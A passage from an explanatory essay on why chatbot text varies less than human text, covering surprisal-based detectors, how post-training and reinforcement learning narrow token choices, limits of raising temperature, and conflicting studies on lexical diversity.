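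The paper tested no recent models. The oldest is GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and the only commercial ones are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper attributes most of the statistical difference between human and machine text to truncation and little to the model. But in its own regression, text from models that don't use the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, was much easier to distinguish from human text. Truncation works by the same arithmetic in any model, but the other findings may not apply to the chatbots of 2026.

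### The rise and fall of surprisal

An average hides a great deal about how a text unfolds. Consider three texts of eight tokens each:

| Text | Surprisal of each token, in bits | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Peaks far apart | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Peaks together | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 | 2 | 12 |

All three have the same average surprisal, and therefore the same perplexity. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is different for the steady text but the same for the other two. Those two differ only in the order of their tokens. Subtracting each token's surprisal from the next one's gives jumps of 0, 0, 8, −8, 0, 0, 8 when the peaks are far apart, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 when they are together.

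*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, a detector based on this idea. It uses GPT-2 to calculate the surprisal of every token in a text and computes nine numbers from the results. Four describe the average, variance and lopsidedness of the surprisals and how extreme their outliers are, regardless of order. The other five describe the jumps in surprisal between neighbouring tokens and the changes from one jump to the next. A classifier then learns from examples which combinations of these numbers are typical of human text and which of machine text.

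On a collection of human and machine texts from many sources, the classifier scored 0.82 with the four order-free numbers and 0.88 with all nine, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Basani and Chen also retrained the classifier with one number removed at a time. Removing average surprisal lowered the score by only 0.0013, so the average added almost nothing once the classifier had the measures of how surprisal moves through a text. Removing the measure of how irregular the changes between jumps are lowered the score by 0.0263.

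Human and machine texts can still have different averages. In the pair's comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the machine essays had both a lower average and a lower variance. The classifier could partly reconstruct a missing average from the other eight numbers, and even the largest drop is modest. But the results show that the order and spread of surprising words carry information that perplexity leaves out.

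Basani and Chen argue that surprisal varies less in machine text because models choose each token to maximise likelihood, but sampling draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Truncation and low temperatures are a likelier cause. Both make improbable tokens rarer, and losing a few tokens with very high surprisal lowers a text's variance much more than its average. Post-training could also reduce the variation by changing the model's probabilities before sampling.

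Legal contracts could be hard to distinguish from machine text because their rigid wording tends to have low surprisal. DivEye was correct about 99.5% of the time on contract clauses from American company filings. Basani and Chen suggest that surprisal in contracts peaks sharply where a specific term or condition interrupts the boilerplate. However, they trained DivEye on three quarters of the same collection, so it may simply have learned what contracts look like.

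Stech complains that machine text varies in the wrong places. These measurements support the part of that complaint about rhythm, at least for the older models tested. They can't support the part about purpose because, as Hua and Raley argue, surprisal doesn't separate errors from inventions.

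## How post-training narrows the choices that sampling works on

The calibration argument applies to base models, whose text at T = 1 is statistically close to human text. But chatbots use post-trained models, so how much sampling varies their text depends on how much that training has narrowed their distributions. Several developers have released both the base and post-trained versions of the same model, so researchers can compare the two directly.

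### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, made this comparison using the branching factor. The answers a model could give to a prompt form a tree that splits wherever more than one token is possible. If the whole answer has an entropy of *H* bits and is *N* tokens long, the branching factor is

*B* = 2^(*H*/*N*)

which is the perplexity, or effective number of choices, at a typical step. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have two bits per token and a branching factor of 4. If every second token were certain, the average would fall to one bit and the branching factor to 2.

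Small differences in branching factor compound over a text. A branching factor of 4 allows the equivalent of about a million equally likely texts of ten tokens, while a branching factor of 1.2 allows about six. But at 100 tokens, even 1.2 allows about 80 million, so a narrow model can still word a long answer differently each time.

Nobody can list the whole tree, so the team estimated its size from samples. For each prompt, they sampled 50 answers at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. For short answers, they calculated the entropy at every step and took the average. For long ones, they averaged the surprisal of the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation and approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

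Researchers tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, news, stories, writing tasks with banned words, and strings of random characters. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training typically made it two to five times lower, and at the start of some answers it fell tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than a model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

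The figures depend on the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.9, a step where one token has a probability of 0.97 counts as having exactly one choice. A low temperature also narrows a base model's choices, so on science questions at T = 0.6, the base version of Llama 3 70B had nearly the same branching factor (1.31) as the post-trained version (1.28).

The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a random string. To find out why, the team replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model's earlier words therefore seem to narrow its later choices, whatever the topic. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

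### Assistant-style openings

Yang and colleagues suspected that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin like an assistant, with words such as "Sure", and that base models already have few likely continuations for such beginnings. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but wherever its top token had a low probability, a much smaller post-trained model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them. Some of the drop may occur because the small model replaced the steps where the base model had the most options. The result still fits the earlier test in which "Sure! Happy to help." made base models repeat one metaphor for time.

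Fortier and colleagues also trained base models on instruction examples that included none of the metaphors they later tested. This training could greatly strengthen a base model's existing preference for a metaphor, but it did not create a preference where there was none. How often a metaphor occurs in the original training text did not by itself predict the favourites, which counts against the view that models simply return to whatever they have read most often.

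Post-training usually has several stages, and researchers disagree about which one narrows a model most. Yang and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 models on story writing. Training on example answers cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42%, and preference training cut it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the cuts were 15% and 26%. In a different set of models, training on example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to 2.17.

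The content of the training data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

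| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, and it lost most of its variety in that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think model after that stage, then learned from a broader mix of sources and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. RL-Zero, which skipped both stages, lost little variety.

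### Why a higher temperature does so little

In the narrow distribution described earlier, one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, which gives 1.2 effective choices. At T = 1.5, these probabilities become 0.88 and 0.04, which gives 1.7 effective choices, and the sampler still picks the top token about seven times in eight. Even at T = 2, the top token has a probability of 0.77.

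The problem is worse with a vocabulary of realistic size. Suppose the three rivals are sensible and have a probability of 0.009 each, and the remaining 0.003 is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that are nonsensical in context. At T = 1.5, the rivals' total probability rises from 2.7% to about 7%, while that of the nonsensical tokens rises from 0.3% to about 41%. Truncating before raising the temperature would remove the nonsensical tokens, but top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1 would also remove the rivals.

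This is one reason why the settings matter less for post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues changed the settings from T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to T = 1 with no truncation, the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was less stable, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

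*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies 14 models to find out why extra randomness adds so little variety. It compares a model's token probabilities with the set of valid answers to a request. A model has good "order calibration" if every token that can lead to a valid answer ranks above every token that can't. It has good "shape calibration" if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. If the request is for a random digit, each digit should get a probability of 0.1. This standard differs from matching human text, because people asked for a random number also favour some numbers.

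The models did badly on both counts. In one test of ranking, the team had a Qwen model write a very short story beginning with "In" and forced it to continue with tokens from far down its ranking. The token at rank 35,007 was "Darth", which led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. The token at rank 208 led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Any cut-off loose enough to keep "Darth" would also keep the token at rank 208.

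To test the shape of the model's probability distribution, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name a random US state. The model ranked the valid tokens first. When the team set the cut-off at each step to keep exactly as many tokens as were valid, and chose a suitable temperature, the model could cover the states evenly with no invalid answers. Top-k, top-p and min-p don't use the number of valid tokens, and none of them matched that result at any setting the team tried. Raising the temperature without a cut-off gave invalid answers a large share of the probability before the states were anywhere near equally likely.

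The losses multiply as answers get longer. The team proved a limit for a simplified model in which valid tokens come first and probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly every answer must be valid, each step with at least two valid options cuts the effective share of valid answers by roughly half or more. Ten such steps would leave less than about a thousandth of that share. Real distributions are messier than this model, and random digits and states are much simpler than essays. In the story test, a compressed version of the Qwen model that generated the stories also labeled which were valid, and its labels matched human judgments about 81% of the time.

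Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. As temperature rises, a model may at first cover more of what people could write, but beyond some point coverage shrinks because the added probability goes mainly to tokens that no one would use in that context. They recommend training a model for wide coverage, then lowering its temperature when quality matters more than variety.

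### Random cities, names and numbers

The narrowing is clearest in requests that call for variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to "Name a random city in the world", using the default settings. The vast majority of answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with and without the user's chat history. Most people wouldn't think of Valparaíso first, so the answers were uniform even though there was no obvious choice, as with Sir Whiskerflame.

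*Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* reports a larger informal test that Smith ran on five Claude models in early 2026, with Claude's help in analysing the results and writing the article. Smith asked the models about 37,500 times in total for a random male or female first name. Given the simplest request for a male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times. If the true probability of "Marcus" were 97%, 100 in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the probability was probably at least that high.

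Across all the prompts Smith tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers had an entropy of 4.47 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 22 equally likely names. The newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had about 6.3 bits, or about 79 names. Smith doesn't know whether training or default settings caused the difference. The test had no human comparison. Smith says a person asked for thousands of random names would also keep returning to a few.

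Smith's test can't separate the effect of post-training because Anthropic has not released the base models. West and Potts (2025) did so in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* by comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions at two sizes. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were much closer to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, which people share. The 70-billion-parameter models did worse on this test than the 8-billion ones.

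The post-trained models looked better when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers have no repeats only about once in 650 tries. Every post-trained model most often gave no repeats, while the base models most often gave three, as random draws do.

The pair also had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the probabilities of their next moves and played the best reply. A player who picks each move with equal probability breaks even against this program in the long run. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. The gap was 21 points for the version trained only on example answers and 50 points for Llama Instruct.

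Their last test was four poetry contests, each with 15 four-line poems by three large models. Readers always picked a base model's poem as the most original but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This supports the suspicion that raters steer models towards agreeable prose, though four contests is a small sample.

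### Entropy under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers can narrow a model's distribution even without raters. The model is rewarded only for answers it has sampled. If it solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by an equally good one 20% of the time, the first method is rewarded three times as often, and each reward makes that method more likely.

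*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, includes the log of one run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If the program used natural logarithms, as most do, the effective number of choices for the next token fell from 1.21 to 1.07.

Developers want some of this narrowing. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, *R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*, where *R* is performance, *H* is the average entropy per token, and *a* and *b* are constants. Since exp(*H*) is the effective number of choices, performance in this formula rises linearly as that number falls. For example, a model that learns to put nearly all its probability on the right step, instead of splitting it with a wrong one, has lower entropy and gives better answers.

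But if entropy falls too early, the model stops trying methods that might have worked better. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a term that rewards higher entropy to the training objective. A stronger term prevented the early collapse and gave better test results. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that runs whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than runs that kept it steady, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) linked a more severe collapse to worse calibration. Developers therefore have reason to preserve some entropy, though for better problem-solving rather than livelier prose.

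A collapse in variety on rewarded problems does not always spread to a model's other writing. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, whose post-training was only reinforcement learning, kept about 100% of the base model's variety on a story-writing task that its training did not reward.

### Evidence on the other side

The most direct challenge comes from Mahapatra (2026), *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, which compares how often 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", appear in text from 17 models and in human text. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, the two did not differ significantly (all *p* > 0.25). Mahapatra concludes that preference training does not make the distortion of style worse.

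The data support that conclusion only weakly. The average feature became more overused in three of the four pairs, including OLMo 1B, where it rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate. In the fourth pair it fell slightly, from 12.4 to 10.6 times. The test used only 24 features, a few of which vary widely, so it could easily miss a large effect. Only two of the pairs included training on human preferences, and overuse rose in one and fell in the other. The study counts features of style and does not measure how probability is spread over next tokens, so it doesn't conflict with the branching factor results.

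Another objection is that only variety among answers good enough to use should count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures variety this way and finds that every kind of post-training it tested increases it. The good answers repeat one another more, but there are so many more of them that the total variety still goes up.

Base models can produce more varied answers than post-trained models, but someone who simply types a request may get less variety from them. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave three model families 22 tasks with many valid answers, generated 100 answers per task at T = 1, and counted the distinct valid ones. When the prompt only described the task, base models averaged 5.8 and post-trained models 11.7, because fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid. When the prompt gave three examples,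 base models averaged 37.2 and post-trained models 21.5.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and among correct answers alone. On a programming test, only 38% of the drop remained among correct answers, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In story writing, the post-trained models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but language models acting as judges preferred them more than 97% of the time.

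The amount of narrowing also varies between models, so knowing that a chatbot has had post-training is not enough to predict how much it will repeat itself. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those with similar wording. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 9.28 groups per question, the version trained on example answers averaged 8.63, and the version that also had preference training averaged 8.01. For this last version, all ten answers fell into one group on 4% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for Qwen3 14B.

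### Training for variety

Since temperature can't recover most of the lost variety, several groups have tried changing the training. Sorensen and colleagues start from a base model and train it on more than 40 data sources in which many answers are right, such as people's differing opinions, poems in a given form, or draws from a random distribution. Each training example describes a task and gives several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict every answer from the description and the answers before it. Because many answers could come next, the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them.

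Given only a description of the task, the resulting models averaged 36.7 distinct valid answers out of 100. The version based on Gemma 3 12B gave 40.5, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and post-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new version gave 37.4, compared with 24.0. The advantage held at all eight temperatures the team tried, from 0.5 to 10. On standard tests of general ability, the new models did about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary post-trained ones. They also often failed to follow requests such as "in five words".

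The recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct suggests that broader training data may achieve some of this without a special method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on examples brought variety closer to the target, whether the model had started with too little or too much.

Other methods change the reward. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists several, including DARLING, which adds a learned measure of variety to the reward, and DivPO, which trains a model to prefer answers that are rare but good. A bonus for variety could lead a model to give more bad answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a case where answers A and B are right, C is wrong, and training multiplies each answer's reward by a bonus for differing from another sample. A model that gives A 90% of the time and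 B 10% is always right but scores 0.18 on average, while one that gives A and B 40% each and C 20% scores 0.48 despite being wrong a fifth of the time. *EliteReplay* (2026) avoids bonuses by collecting varied correct solutions from the base model before reinforcement learning and showing them to the model during it.

Mahapatra tried to prevent the narrowing from the start by training four small models from scratch with different rewards for high entropy. With the strongest reward, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.28 to 0.80. Mahapatra considers this the best setting overall, but the model also became far worse at predicting English, with its perplexity on ordinary text rising from 48 to 787. Random words would have an even higher share of distinct sequences. A reward fifty times weaker raised the share to 0.41 and the perplexity only to 54, which looks like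 a much better trade-off.

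## Variety of vocabulary within machine and human texts

Post-training leaves a chatbot with few likely tokens at most steps, which might limit its vocabulary, but researchers who have counted words disagree about whether it does. Most earlier studies found that people use more varied words than machines do, while several recent ones found the opposite. The findings differ partly because "varied" has several definitions, some of which depend heavily on text length.

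### Measures of lexical diversity

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the pieces a model reads. "The sea was grey and the sky was grey" has nine words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.67.

The first five words of that sentence are all different, so the ratio starts at 1. It falls as words repeat, and keeps falling as the text gets longer. Under Heaps' law, a long essay could have a ratio of 0.25 and a novel ten times as long a ratio of about 0.10, even though the novel has about four times the vocabulary. At that rate of growth, doubling the length of a text lowers its ratio by about a quarter.

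The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this by averaging the ratio over windows of fixed size, such as words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and so on to the end. It is higher when writers don't repeat a word soon after using it, but it ignores repetition over distances longer than the window. Suppose a model writes a 200-word passage with 120 different words, then repeats it 24 times. The type-token ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.024, but the MATTR hardly changes, because the repeats are 200 words apart and each window covers only 50.

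MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words a text runs before it repeats too much. A program reads the text word by word and keeps a running type-token ratio. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the program records the length of the stretch and starts again from the next word. In the sentence about the sea, the ratio is 0.75 after eight words and 0.67 after nine, so the first stretch is nine words long. Ordinary prose scores around a hundred. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that imitate patients with depression, averages the scores from a forward and a backward pass. It leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient, because MTLD is unstable for very short texts.

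Simpson's index is the probability that two words drawn at random from a text are the same word:

*D* = Σ *p*²

where *p* is each word's share of the text. A lower value means more variety, although some researchers turn the scale round. In the sentence about the sea, three words have a share of 2/9 and three have 1/9, which gives 15/81, or 0.19. The commonest words dominate the index. If *the* makes up 6% of a text, it adds 0.0036, while a word that occurs once in a thousand adds 0.000001. So a writer can improve the score a good deal by using *the* less often, and hardly at all by using rare words.

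None of these measures accounts for meaning. A writer who refers to one person as "the author", "the novelist" and "the writer" in successive sentences scores higher than one who repeats "the author", whether or not this improves the passage. Random words score highest of all. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tracked a model called OLMo through training and found that its lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the start, when it was still producing random tokens.

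### Studies in which machines use more varied words

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compares essays that people and ChatGPT models wrote in response to the same TOEFL question. The question asks whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specialising in one, and calls for at least 250 words. The 240 human writers were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, with 30 native and 30 non-native English speakers at each of four levels of education, from high school to doctorate. Four ChatGPT models each wrote 30 essays at their default temperature.

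The team scored every essay on six measures: length, number of different words, MATTR over 50 words, how evenly the words are distributed, how often a word is repeated within 20 words, and how many words share a meaning. The models scored as more diverse on all six. The table shows the averages for three of these measures, along with the type-token ratio calculated from the first two columns.

| Writers | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Different words per 50 (MATTR) |
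|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all eight groups) | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

Two of the six dimensions differ mostly because the models wrote more. Shared meanings barely differed, at 1.03 for people and 1.04 for the models. The strongest evidence of a difference is in the MATTR and in close repetition. On close repetition, the human groups scored between 16 and 17 and the models between 5 and 9 (lower means fewer repeats). A simple classifier that used only the four measures unrelated to length correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote 70 of 72 new essays.

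The eight human groups hardly differed from one another. Their average MATTR scores all lay between 38.3 and 38.7, and a classifier that tried to tell native from non-native writers was right 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Kendro and colleagues had expected some variation. They suggest that the question gave better-educated writers little chance to show their vocabulary, and that people paid a flat fee may have hurried. The human texts averaged 273 words, just above the required minimum, which is consistent with hurrying. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT repeats words less than paid volunteers do, but a comparison with novelists or journalists would be a harder test.

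In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 by eight open models in five genres: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The average machine text had a type-token ratio two standard deviations above the human average, which is higher than about 98% of human texts if human scores follow a bell curve.

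Shan and colleagues also report that machine text has higher entropy, which they measured from the word frequencies within a finished document. This is compatible with other researchers' finding that post-trained models have low entropy over the next token, because a chatbot can use different words about equally often in a document even if it had almost no choice of next token at any step.

Since the raw type-token ratio tends to be higher in short texts, the team checked whether length explained the result. They sorted the texts into four bands by length and trained a new classifier on each band, and lexical diversity was the most useful of the 14 features in all four. However, it did not help the classifier identify texts by GPT-OSS 120B, which were much harder to tell from human ones (79% accuracy, against 92% or more for the other seven models).

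The results for commercial models are similar. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, calculated MTLD for 72 combinations of model and type of text. Every model scored above the human texts of the same type. The gap was widest where the human texts were shortest, so length may have exaggerated it. The fairest comparison is probably email, where human and machine messages were about equally long. Human emails from Enron averaged 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). A model with a high MTLD could still repeat itself in other ways. Mistral Large ranked in the middle for MTLD but scored 91.2 on the benchmark's scale for repeated openers.

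### Studies in which people use more varied words

Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies that compared machine and human writing. Seven found lower lexical diversity in machine text and two found higher, and the survey describes lower diversity as an almost universal finding. But 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT when most of them appeared, and Terčon and Dobrovoljc accept that most of the findings may apply mainly to that model. They also caution that 40 of the studies examined English and only nine used more than one prompt.

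Guo and colleagues tested six open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters on five tasks: continuing Wikipedia articles, translating news from French, summarising BBC articles, supplying the next line of a dialogue, and writing stories from prompts on Reddit. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They pooled all the answers to a task rather than scoring each text separately, then drew 40,000 single words from the pool and calculated what share were distinct. They did the same for sequences of two and three words, and averaged the three results.

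The models generally used a less varied vocabulary than people, most clearly in stories. Dialogue was the main exception, because the human dialogue was scripted for learners of English and kept to everyday topics, while the models tended to write about more complicated ones.

The same study found that, in stories generated at a temperature of 0.6, the instruction-tuned versions of all six models used more varied words than the base versions but were less varied in sentence structure and meaning. Base models are prone to loops at that temperature, so part of the gain in vocabulary may be due to fewer loops. But the result shows that post-training can narrow what a model writes about and how it builds sentences without shrinking its vocabulary.

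*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news articles by people with articles by older and newer models, using Simpson's index and a measure based on entropy. The diversity of human news stayed stable over time, while the newer, instruction-tuned models were much less diverse than the older ones, especially in vocabulary. The paper counts lexical types, which are the categories a formal grammar of English uses to sort words by how they behave in a sentence. A text could use many different nouns and still draw on few categories, so the result may be compatible with a rising MATTR.

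### Temperature and decoding settings

A higher temperature generally produces more varied words. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built two large collections of machine text to match existing collections of human text, one in English and one in Czech. They split each human text in two, asked a model to continue the first 500 words in the same manner and style, and kept the rest for comparison. The collections cover 13 models, most of which wrote one version at temperature 0 and another at temperature 1.

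The team measured MATTR over windows of 100 words. Every model scored at least as high at T = 1 as at T = 0 in both languages, except DeepSeek in Czech. Several Anthropic models came close to the human texts at both temperatures, but they had 500 words of human prose to imitate, far more guidance than a chatbot usually gets. A higher score is not always an improvement, since the oldest model's Czech often resembled nonsense poetry at T = 1.

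Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tried many more settings on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had the model answer the corresponding prompts under 37 settings, with a length limit that roughly matched the human texts. The table gives some of the results.

| Setting | MTLD | Simpson's index × 100 (lower = more varied) |
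|---|---|---|
| Human text | 94.6 | 0.66 |
| T = 0.5 | 28.2 | 0.96 |
| T = 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.87 |
| T = 0.9 | 70.2 | 0.73 |
| T = 1 | 121.4 | 0.57 |
| T = 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.22 |
| T = 1.3 | 15,264.9 | 0.02 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 69.8 | 0.74 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 83.7 | 0.67 |
| Top-k, *k* = 100 | 81.7 | 0.68 |
| Eta sampling, 0.0001 | 93.5 | 0.65 |
| Repetition penalty, 1.05 | 428.2 | 0.31 |

Eta sampling, a form of truncation, gave the closest match. At this setting it discards only tokens with a probability below 0.0001, and fewer still when the probability is spread over many tokens. Without truncation, the human level of MTLD falls between temperatures 0.9 and 1. At 0.7, a common setting, the model scored less than half the human level. A researcher testing only this model could therefore conclude that machines have a poor vocabulary at 0.7 or an extremely rich one at 1.1.

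The MTLD score of 15,264.9 is an extrapolation, because the texts averaged only about 440 tokens. When a text ends before the ratio of different words to total words has dropped to 0.72, the usual method estimates how long the stretch would have lasted. A 440-word text in which 99% of the words were different would score about 12,000. Output with a score this high is nonsense, which is why it repeats so few words. Even the mildest repetition penalty raised MTLD to more than four times the human level.

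Shan and colleagues had an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Their classifier told the model's texts from human ones 82.2%, 80.7% and 79.5% of the time, so a higher temperature made the machine texts only slightly harder to recognise. Lexical diversity was the strongest of the 14 signals at all three temperatures.

This effect is far smaller than in the experiment with 37 settings, probably for two reasons. Shan and colleagues kept top-p at 0.9 throughout, which removed most of the improbable tokens that a high temperature would otherwise let in. Their model had also been through post-training, so its distributions were presumably already narrow. In that case, the model avoids repeating words because of what it learned, with little influence from the sampler. Their ranking shows only that the diversity score remained useful,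 not how much it changed with temperature.

Temperature affects a text's vocabulary more than what the text is about. When Guo and colleagues raised it towards 1.2, most of the models' stories had a more varied vocabulary, but the variety of meaning followed no consistent trend. Peeperkorn and colleagues found much the same in stories generated by Llama 2.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in text length can make two measures of variety give opposite results for the same texts. In the TOEFL experiment, GPT-3.5's vocabulary was slightly less varied than the human writers' by type-token ratio (0.46 against 0.48) but more varied by MATTR (41.3 against 38.5). The results differ because GPT-3.5's essays were 70% longer. A study of GPT-3.5 that relied on the raw ratio could easily have reached the same conclusion as the seven in the survey. Length seems to have a similar effect in Hindi,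 where *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) found that most models use more distinct words than human authors but have lower type-token ratios.

Comparisons of machine and human text depend as much on the human writers as on the machines. Paid volunteers answering a test question, people writing office emails and Reddit users telling stories for pleasure set very different standards. The clearest example is a benchmark on which the models did badly except when compared with scripted dialogues for language learners. A finding that machines beat human writing should always say who wrote the human text.

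The prompt also has a large effect, especially when a model edits a text instead of writing one. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology, using ten prompts of the kind their colleagues use. The improved versions tended to have lower lexical diversity by Simpson's index, though the researchers describe the overall results as mixed. Shan and colleagues had three newer models edit 1,000 human texts with 31 different instructions and found a small increase on average. Correcting grammar lowered the type-token ratio (an effect size of −0.30), while requests to be more concise raised it the most (0.80). However, shortening a text raises the ratio even if its vocabulary hasn't improved.

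Newer models may have richer vocabularies than older ones. One study in the survey, by Herbold and colleagues, found that human essays were more lexically diverse than GPT-3.5's and less diverse than GPT-4's. In the TOEFL experiment, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini were further from the human writers than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. This difference between models would explain only part of why studies from 2023 and 2026 tend to disagree, because GPT-3.5 also scored higher than the human writers on MATTR in that experiment, and *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found a decline in news writing.

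The last difference is between measuring variety in one text and in a collection. Suppose ten people ask a chatbot for a sentence about a harbour at night. It answers "Lanterns flicker softly while old harbour cats wait" each time, changing only the animal. Ten other people write their own sentences, such as "The rain came and the rain went away". Each human sentence has eight words, six of them different, and shares only *the* and *and* with the others. No chatbot sentence repeats a word, but the ten together use fewer different words than the ten human sentences.

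| | Type-token ratio of each sentence | Type-token ratio of all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 8/8 = 1.00 | 17/80 = 0.21 |
| People | 6/8 = 0.75 | 42/80 = 0.53 |

Each of the chatbot's sentences has a more varied vocabulary than any of the human ones, but its collection as a whole has a much less varied one. MATTR and MTLD would not detect this because researchers apply them to one text at a time. The pooled method that Guo and colleagues used can detect it, which may partly explain why their models scored lower than people. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* also found a higher type-token ratio for people when it compared whole collections of eight million words. So a chatbot's essay may well have a wider vocabulary than a person's, while a thousand of its essays have a narrower one than essays by a thousand people.

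A wide vocabulary doesn't make the next word hard to guess either. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human and machine texts. The machine texts had an MTLD about 32% higher and used longer and less common words, yet their average surprisal was 6.5% lower. According to the paper, a text can use uncommon words in contexts that make them easy to predict. For example, *tapestry* is a fairly rare word, but few readers of chatbot prose would be surprised to see it after "a rich".

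## Stock phrases and style in machine text compared with human speech and writing

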